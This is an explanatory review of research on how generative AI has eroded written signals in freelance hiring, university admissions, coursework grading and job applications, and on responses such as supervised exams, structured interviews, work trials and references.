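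After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% in the most exposed fields relative to unexposed ones, while the contribution of price rose by 1.1%. In the final year, the fall was 10.1% and the rise was 1.8%. The contribution of reputation fell about as much as that of self-description, even though reputation comes from client reviews, which freelancers can't write with a chatbot.

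Part of the 7.8% arises because the four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, and demand fell by 7% in the most exposed fields. A profile also shows what kind of work someone does, so when clients stop hiring translators, the method attributes some of the loss to translators' profiles.

Comparisons between stronger and weaker workers are more informative. Workers with strong profiles were in greater demand than those with weak ones, but their lead shrank by 6% more in the most exposed fields, and by 10% more in the final year. Demand also shifted toward cheaper workers by 8% in the final year, though the estimate for the whole period is too imprecise to rely on.

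Siddiq and Zhang think AI is making freelancers more interchangeable. If a weak translator with a chatbot produces nearly the same text as a strong one, employers have little reason to pay for a strong record, even an accurate one. Employers who expect similar output from everyone will look for a lower price, whereas losing trust in letters makes them look for a better signal. Both could be happening at once, and the pressure for lower prices should grow as more freelancers use AI for the work itself.

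| | Galdin and Silbert | Cui and colleagues | Siddiq and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Freelancer.com | Freelancer.com | Upwork |
| Records end | July 2024 | September 2023 | March 2026 |
| Outcome | Who wins a job | Callbacks and offers | Contracts per worker |
| Weight on tailoring | Down | Down | Not measured |
| Weight on reputation | Up | Up for callbacks | Down in exposed fields |
| Weight on price | Unchanged | Unchanged | Up in exposed fields |

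The Upwork and Freelancer.com records cover different periods, which may explain some of the conflict. The effects on Upwork were largest in 2025 and 2026, after the Freelancer.com records end. Timing probably doesn't explain all of the conflict, because the contribution of reputation on Upwork had already fallen on average in the period up to early 2025.

The measures differ too. The Freelancer.com studies measure which applicants for a job the employer prefers, while Siddiq and Zhang have no data on proposals or job posts. They also measure only differences between fields, so their comparison would miss a greater reliance on reputation that was common to all fields. And clients on Upwork can search profiles and invite workers directly, so letters may matter less there to begin with. No study has applied one method to both platforms over the same years, so we can't tell from the records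 how much each of these differences contributes.

The jobs themselves may also have changed. The Upwork data can't fully separate a change in clients' judgment from a change in what they post, as UCLA Anderson Review's *The Declining Power of Your Human Capital in the Age of AI* points out. Employers use AI to write too. In Wiles and Horton's field experiment, reported in *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, employers who received AI-written drafts were 19% more likely to post a job but made no more hires. Their posts were more generic, which gives even a conscientious applicant less to respond to. But employers who never meant to hire can't explain much of the change on Freelancer.com, since the share of jobs filled there fell by only 3%.

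### From gig jobs to ordinary employment

The proposals in these records averaged about 90 words before ChatGPT, for jobs worth a couple of hundred dollars at most. A cover letter for a permanent job takes longer to write, and the employer has more to lose from a bad choice, so has more reason to check. Salaried applicants also rarely compete on price, so the simulated fall in wages might not carry over to them. Siddiq and Zhang suspect that freelance work is especially easy to commoditize because it comes in separate pieces with clear deliverables.

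Ordinary hiring may be more vulnerable in other ways. Cui and colleagues point out that most employers have no public reviews of applicants to consult, especially for people seeking a first job. Freelancer.com also limits workers to six applications a month on the free plan and 100 on the cheapest plan with the AI Bid Writer. Cui and colleagues think this may be why they saw no surge in applications after the tool launched. Most job sites have no such limit, and LinkedIn reported a 45% rise in applications in a year.

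The level of competition among applicants could also determine whether AI-written applications do harm. Galdin and Silbert argue that when competition is fierce, applicants will use AI to look as good as possible for every job. When work is easier to find, they might instead use it to explain which jobs they want, and employers would learn more from their letters than before.

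## Essays, coursework and the move to supervised tests and work trials

Clients on a freelance platform who stop trusting proposals can still compare prices and reputation scores. Admissions offices can turn to grades, but many grades are based on essays and problem sets that a chatbot can do.

### Admissions essays

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to a competitive public policy master's program in the United States between 2020 and 2025. Since 2023, applicants have had to sign a statement that they did not use generative AI. In 2025, 56% of them still submitted at least one essay that the detection tool GPTZero flagged as probably written mostly by AI. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones. GPTZero flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, so false alarms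 can't explain these figures. The true shares are probably higher, because detectors miss some AI writing.

The essays improved after ChatGPT's release, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, but the program was less likely to admit applicants who used AI. In the 2023 and 2024 admissions rounds, Isley and colleagues found that each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission. Adjusting for around 400 other facts about the applicants reduced the gap to 1.5 points, so most of it reflected other differences between applicants. Differences missing from the data could explain some of the rest. The typical AI user submitted two or three such essays, which corresponds to an adjusted gap of about 3.5 points, or 6 points when comparing essays of similar quality.

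The office did not use detection software, so any penalty had to come from readers' own suspicions. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each. Given one AI-written essay and one human-written essay, the officers would find the AI-written one more suspicious about 70% of the time, assuming GPTZero classified the essays correctly. They also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. The recruiters in the Dutch cover letter experiment did no better than chance, perhaps because they were looking for letters that students had written with some help from ChatGPT, rather than essays written mostly by AI.

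An essay can therefore still affect an applicant's chances, but partly by showing how well the applicant hides AI use. It is hard to see why a public policy school would want to select for this ability to game the process.

The penalty may also be larger for low-income applicants. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, examined 81,663 applications to a selective US university from the 2020 to 2024 admissions rounds. Among 2024 applicants with similar grades and test scores, an essay estimated to be 20% AI text was associated with 33% lower odds of admission for those with a low-income fee waiver and 17% lower odds for everyone else. The low-income applicants who used AI wrote slightly shorter essays with a less varied vocabulary, but differences in style explained little of the gap.

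In 2020, the applicants this university admitted used slightly more varied words and more complex sentences than those it rejected. By 2024, these differences had largely disappeared. They were already shrinking before ChatGPT, but shrank faster afterwards. Lee and colleagues measured only style here, so the content of the essays may still have helped the university choose.

Some evidence suggests that content has become more alike too. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words but expressed more similar ideas, and raters found them more creative. Readers swayed by varied vocabulary may not notice that they are learning less about how applicants think.

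### Coursework and take-home exams

Universities had early evidence that their markers struggled to spot AI-written work. In 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading reported submitting GPT-4's answers to unsupervised psychology exams under the names of 33 invented students. Markers missed 94% of the submissions, and on average gave them higher grades than real students received.

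The effect on real grades is less dramatic. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analyzed more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a Texas university between 2018 and 2025. After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose 13 percentage points more in courses made up entirely of writing and coding tasks than in courses with none. In the average course, 24% of the tasks were writing and coding, which implies an increase of about 3 points.

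Chirikov's best evidence that students were handing in AI's work, rather than learning more with its help, is that the increase varied with how much homework counted towards the grade. It was close to zero where homework counted for 30% of the grade or less, and 16 points larger where homework counted for more. If students had been learning more, their exam marks should have risen as well.

Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, followed 138,386 students from 2016 to 2025 and found no robust increase in grades in courses that relied more on unsupervised work. They could rule out an average effect of more than 0.11 points on a four-point scale, less than half the step from B− to B. On a common scale, their estimates are mostly compatible with Chirikov's, and the researchers disagree more about whether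 effects of this size matter than about how large they are.

The average grade matters less to someone reading a transcript than whether grades still rank students correctly. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found that students' test scores from before college predicted their grades as well as ever, even in courses more exposed to AI. This is reassuring, but employers want grades to show what students have learned since those tests, and grades could become a worse measure of that even if test scores still predict them equally well. Instructors may also have protected grades by relying less on unsupervised work. Courses have been moving away from it since the pandemic, though they still use more of it than they did before the pandemic.

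Comparing the same students' supervised and unsupervised marks gives a more direct test. In March 2026, Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, gave 86 students a closed-book exam to do at home. According to Fortune (2026), he wanted to spare them the stress of a classroom exam after a campus shooting wounded two of them. The average mark was 96 out of 100, although his earlier and easier midterms had averaged between 65 and 80. After he announced a supervised final, 27 students dropped the course or skipped the exam, and the remaining 59 averaged 49.

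Nerves or a harder final could explain a large fall in marks. But Topaz and Bahl (2026) point out in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* that students who did well on one exam should still have tended to do well on the other. They estimate that the correlation between the two marks should have been about 0.4 to 0.7, but it was 0.06. In studies from before ChatGPT, people's supervised and unsupervised scores correlated at nearly 0.6. The take-home marks at Brown were therefore almost useless for predicting performance in the final. Widespread use of AI would produce this pattern, but so would a final on very different material, and nobody can tell from the marks which students cheated.

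*Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) reports a similar change in a compulsory leadership course in Norway with 1,066 students over five years. The failure rate was between 2% and 6% on take-home exams from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 18% on a supervised, closed-book exam in 2025, while the share of top grades hardly changed. AI can't be the whole explanation, because very few students failed the take-home exam even in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and students in 2025 also couldn't use their books and notes.

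### Bringing exams back under supervision

Supervision is meant to stop students from using AI, so that examiners don't have to prove afterwards that they did. Such proof is hard to get. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English speakers. Isley and colleagues found no such bias in GPTZero, but even a rare error is serious for the student it affects.

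Several institutions with long traditions of trusting students have changed course:

- Stanford's Faculty Senate voted unanimously on April 23, 2026 to permit supervision of in-person exams, Stanford University (2026) announced.
- Princeton's faculty voted on May 11, 2026 to supervise all in-class exams for the first time since 1893, as Bonette (2026) reported in *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*. Much of the demand came from students who thought there was too much cheating, according to AACRAO, an association of university registrars and admissions officers.

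Professional bodies have gone further by giving up most remote exams. ACCA, which qualifies accountants around the world, has held its scheduled exams in test centers since March 2026, except in countries where it has no centers. Its chief executive said online tests had become too difficult to police, as Maatouk (2025) reported in *UK accounting body to scrap remote exams*. The LSAT, the main admissions test for US law schools, returned to test centers in August 2026, as Krinsky announced in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle*. AI was only one reason for such decisions. The LSAT's move followed a cheating scandal in mainland China, according to the ABA Journal.

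Test centers exclude some people. One ACCA student told PQ Magazine they faced a 280-mile round trip for each exam. The LSAT allows remote testing, watched live by a person, for people who live more than 180 miles or three hours from a center and for some whose medical needs a center can't meet. ACCA instead offers disabled candidates extra support at its centers, which helps less if they have trouble getting there.

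Stress is a harder objection to answer, because it can lower the marks of people who know the material. But research from before ChatGPT suggests that supervision has only a modest effect on average. Topaz and Bahl cite a review of 49 studies, which found that unsupervised scores were 0.2 standard deviations higher, and cheating presumably accounts for some of that difference. Some students could still suffer badly, as Serrano feared his would.

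Oral exams are harder to fake than written work because an examiner can ask students to explain their choices. Chirikov found no rise in grades in courses with more oral presentations. But an examiner can hear only one student at a time, and fluent speakers may have an unfair advantage.

A three-hour exam also cannot replace an essay that takes three weeks. A college counselor writing for the James G. Martin Center (2026), a US education policy group, argues that people find new ideas in the act of writing, so an essay teaches as well as measures. This is a good reason to keep assigning essays, but students benefit only if they do the thinking. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) describes a trial with nearly 1,000 school mathematics students in Türkiye, in which access to GPT-4 raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version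 designed to tutor students raised practice scores even more and did not lower exam scores. Teachers could therefore keep long essays as practice and base most of the grade on supervised work, though some students will put little effort into an essay that hardly counts.

### Employers still have to choose whom to test

Employers can supervise applicants too, but they can't do it for everyone. John Hempton, who runs an investment firm, writes in *AI and hiring* (2026) that he used to interview anyone with a reasonable claim to a job who sent a CV personalized to the firm, which meant 40 to 60 short interviews a year. Applications have since risen fivefold, and personalization no longer narrows them down. He now has to reject most applicants without an interview and suspects that he selects poorly.

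Phone interviews have not solved the problem. Some applicants gave Hempton subtle answers to hard questions by phone, then proved ordinary over several hours in person. He suspects they had AI help on the phone. This is one employer's impression, and people can also do worse in person because they are nervous. However, the risk of applicants using AI during an interview was not tested in the trials of AI-led interviews.

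Meeting every applicant in person would prevent this, but three hours with each of 300 applicants would take 900 hours a year. Hempton describes a consulting firm with the same problem. The firm trusts the workshops it uses to choose about 80 recruits from 300 candidates, but no longer knows how to choose those 300 from several thousand applicants who all look good on paper.

Some employers respond by avoiding open applications. In The Markup's *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* (2026), Andrew Losowsky describes getting more than 400 applications for an engineering job within 12 hours. Many applicants explained why they wanted the job in nearly the same four sentences. The news organization took its advertisement off three large job sites in less than a day and relied on its own outreach, which makes it harder for people outside its networks to hear about the job.

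### How well interviews and work samples predict performance

A hiring method that is hard to fake is useful only if it also predicts how well people do the job. The table compares estimates from a 2022 reanalysis of decades of research by Paul Sackett and colleagues with those from an influential 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Each figure is a correlation with job performance, where 0 means the method does not predict performance and 1 means it predicts it perfectly.

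| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against fixed criteria. In a work sample, candidates carry out a task from the job.

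The estimates differ because researchers can observe performance only among people who got the job, and these people vary less than applicants do. Reviewers therefore adjust the correlations upward. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had adjusted too much, especially for studies that tested existing staff. In a 2023 reply, In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth argued that existing staff can also vary less than applicants, so leaving out the adjustment makes the methods look worse than they are. Under either set of estimates, an employer gains a lot by adding structure to an interview, which costs little and need not take more of applicants' time.

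Most of these studies predate chatbots, so their results apply today only where the employer can be sure who is doing the work. Employers can no longer be sure of that when applicants complete a work sample at home.

### Take-home tests and work trials

Anthropic has had to revise a hiring test three times as its own Claude models caught up with applicants. Applicants have to make a program run faster on a simulated chip, and more than 1,000 have taken the test since early 2024, according to Hume's *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. Earlier versions of Claude outperformed more than half the applicants, and Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best of them within the two-hour limit, The Decoder reported. The latest test has odd constraints borrowed from programming puzzles. Models have improved a great deal since Opus 4.5, so this test may soon need replacing too.

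A work trial avoids the problem by letting the employer watch someone work over several days, ask questions and see how the person responds to criticism. It should reveal more than a two-hour task. But a week's trial is much harder for someone with a job or young children. In Spence's terms, the signalling cost depends on free time rather than ability, so the trial partly selects people with time to spare. If it is unpaid, it also selects people who can do without the money. Paying applicants solves the money problem but not the time problem, so a paid day would be fairer than a paid week. It makes most sense for a few finalists.

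### References

A reference takes the applicant very little effort, and a chatbot can write it. Judd Kessler, an economist at the Wharton School, argues in Knowledge at Wharton that this doesn't matter, because a reference gets its credibility from the recommender's reputation. A professor who praises a mediocre student to an employer will find it harder to place the next student.

Kessler and Sara Heller tested the value of references among young people in New York City's summer jobs program. They randomly chose some to be eligible for a letter, asked their supervisors to fill in a short survey, and turned the positive answers into letters. Receiving a letter raised earnings by 4.9% over the next four years. The supervisors didn't write the letters, which supports Kessler's claim that a reference's value doesn't come from the effort of writing it.

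The experiment is weaker evidence that references work because recommenders have a reputation to protect. A supervisor from a summer job may never deal with the young person's next employer again, so has little to lose by being generous. The letters may have helped simply by giving employers information about people with very short work histories. The letters also predate ChatGPT. If references become more important, applicants will have more reason to invent them, and employers may have to phone the recommender.

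References favor people who already know someone whose recommendation would count. Programs could partly remedy this by producing letters for young people who would not have asked for them, as the one in the New York experiment did. But when Kessler invited some of these young people to apply for a job, only 41% of those with a letter included it. In an earlier column, Kessler suggests that applicants show interest by meeting current employees for coffee, because an hour spent that way can't be spent on another application. This is much easier for people who live nearby and know whom to ask.

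### Whether to allow AI in a test

One objection to tests that ban AI is that graduates will use it at work, so the tests measure them under artificial conditions. The Norwegian researchers acknowledge this objection to the supervised exam in their own course. Defenders of a ban reply that a qualification should show what its holder can do independently, and that someone who knows the subject is better able to notice when AI is wrong.

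Allowing AI makes a test more realistic, but the test still has to distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones. *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (2025) reports that the 41 students in a Python course averaged 93% on short take-home quizzes that allowed AI and 63% on supervised exams that didn't. When almost everyone scores near the top, it is hard to tell from the marks who is better, even if the task closely resembles the job.

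Anthropic's experience shows that it is hard to keep a hiring test realistic, even when the employer wants to. Hume's test let applicants use AI, as they would at work. Once the model could match the best applicants on its own, the company could no longer tell from a high score whether the applicant had contributed anything. It replaced the realistic task with a puzzle.

Whether to allow AI should depend on what the evaluator needs to know. A university certifying that someone understands statistics has good reason to ban AI for at least part of the assessment. An employer hiring someone to work with AI should allow it and give every candidate the same model, after checking how well the model does the task alone. If the model does as well as the best candidates, the employer needs a different task, and should probably also ask whether the job still depends on the skill the old task measured.
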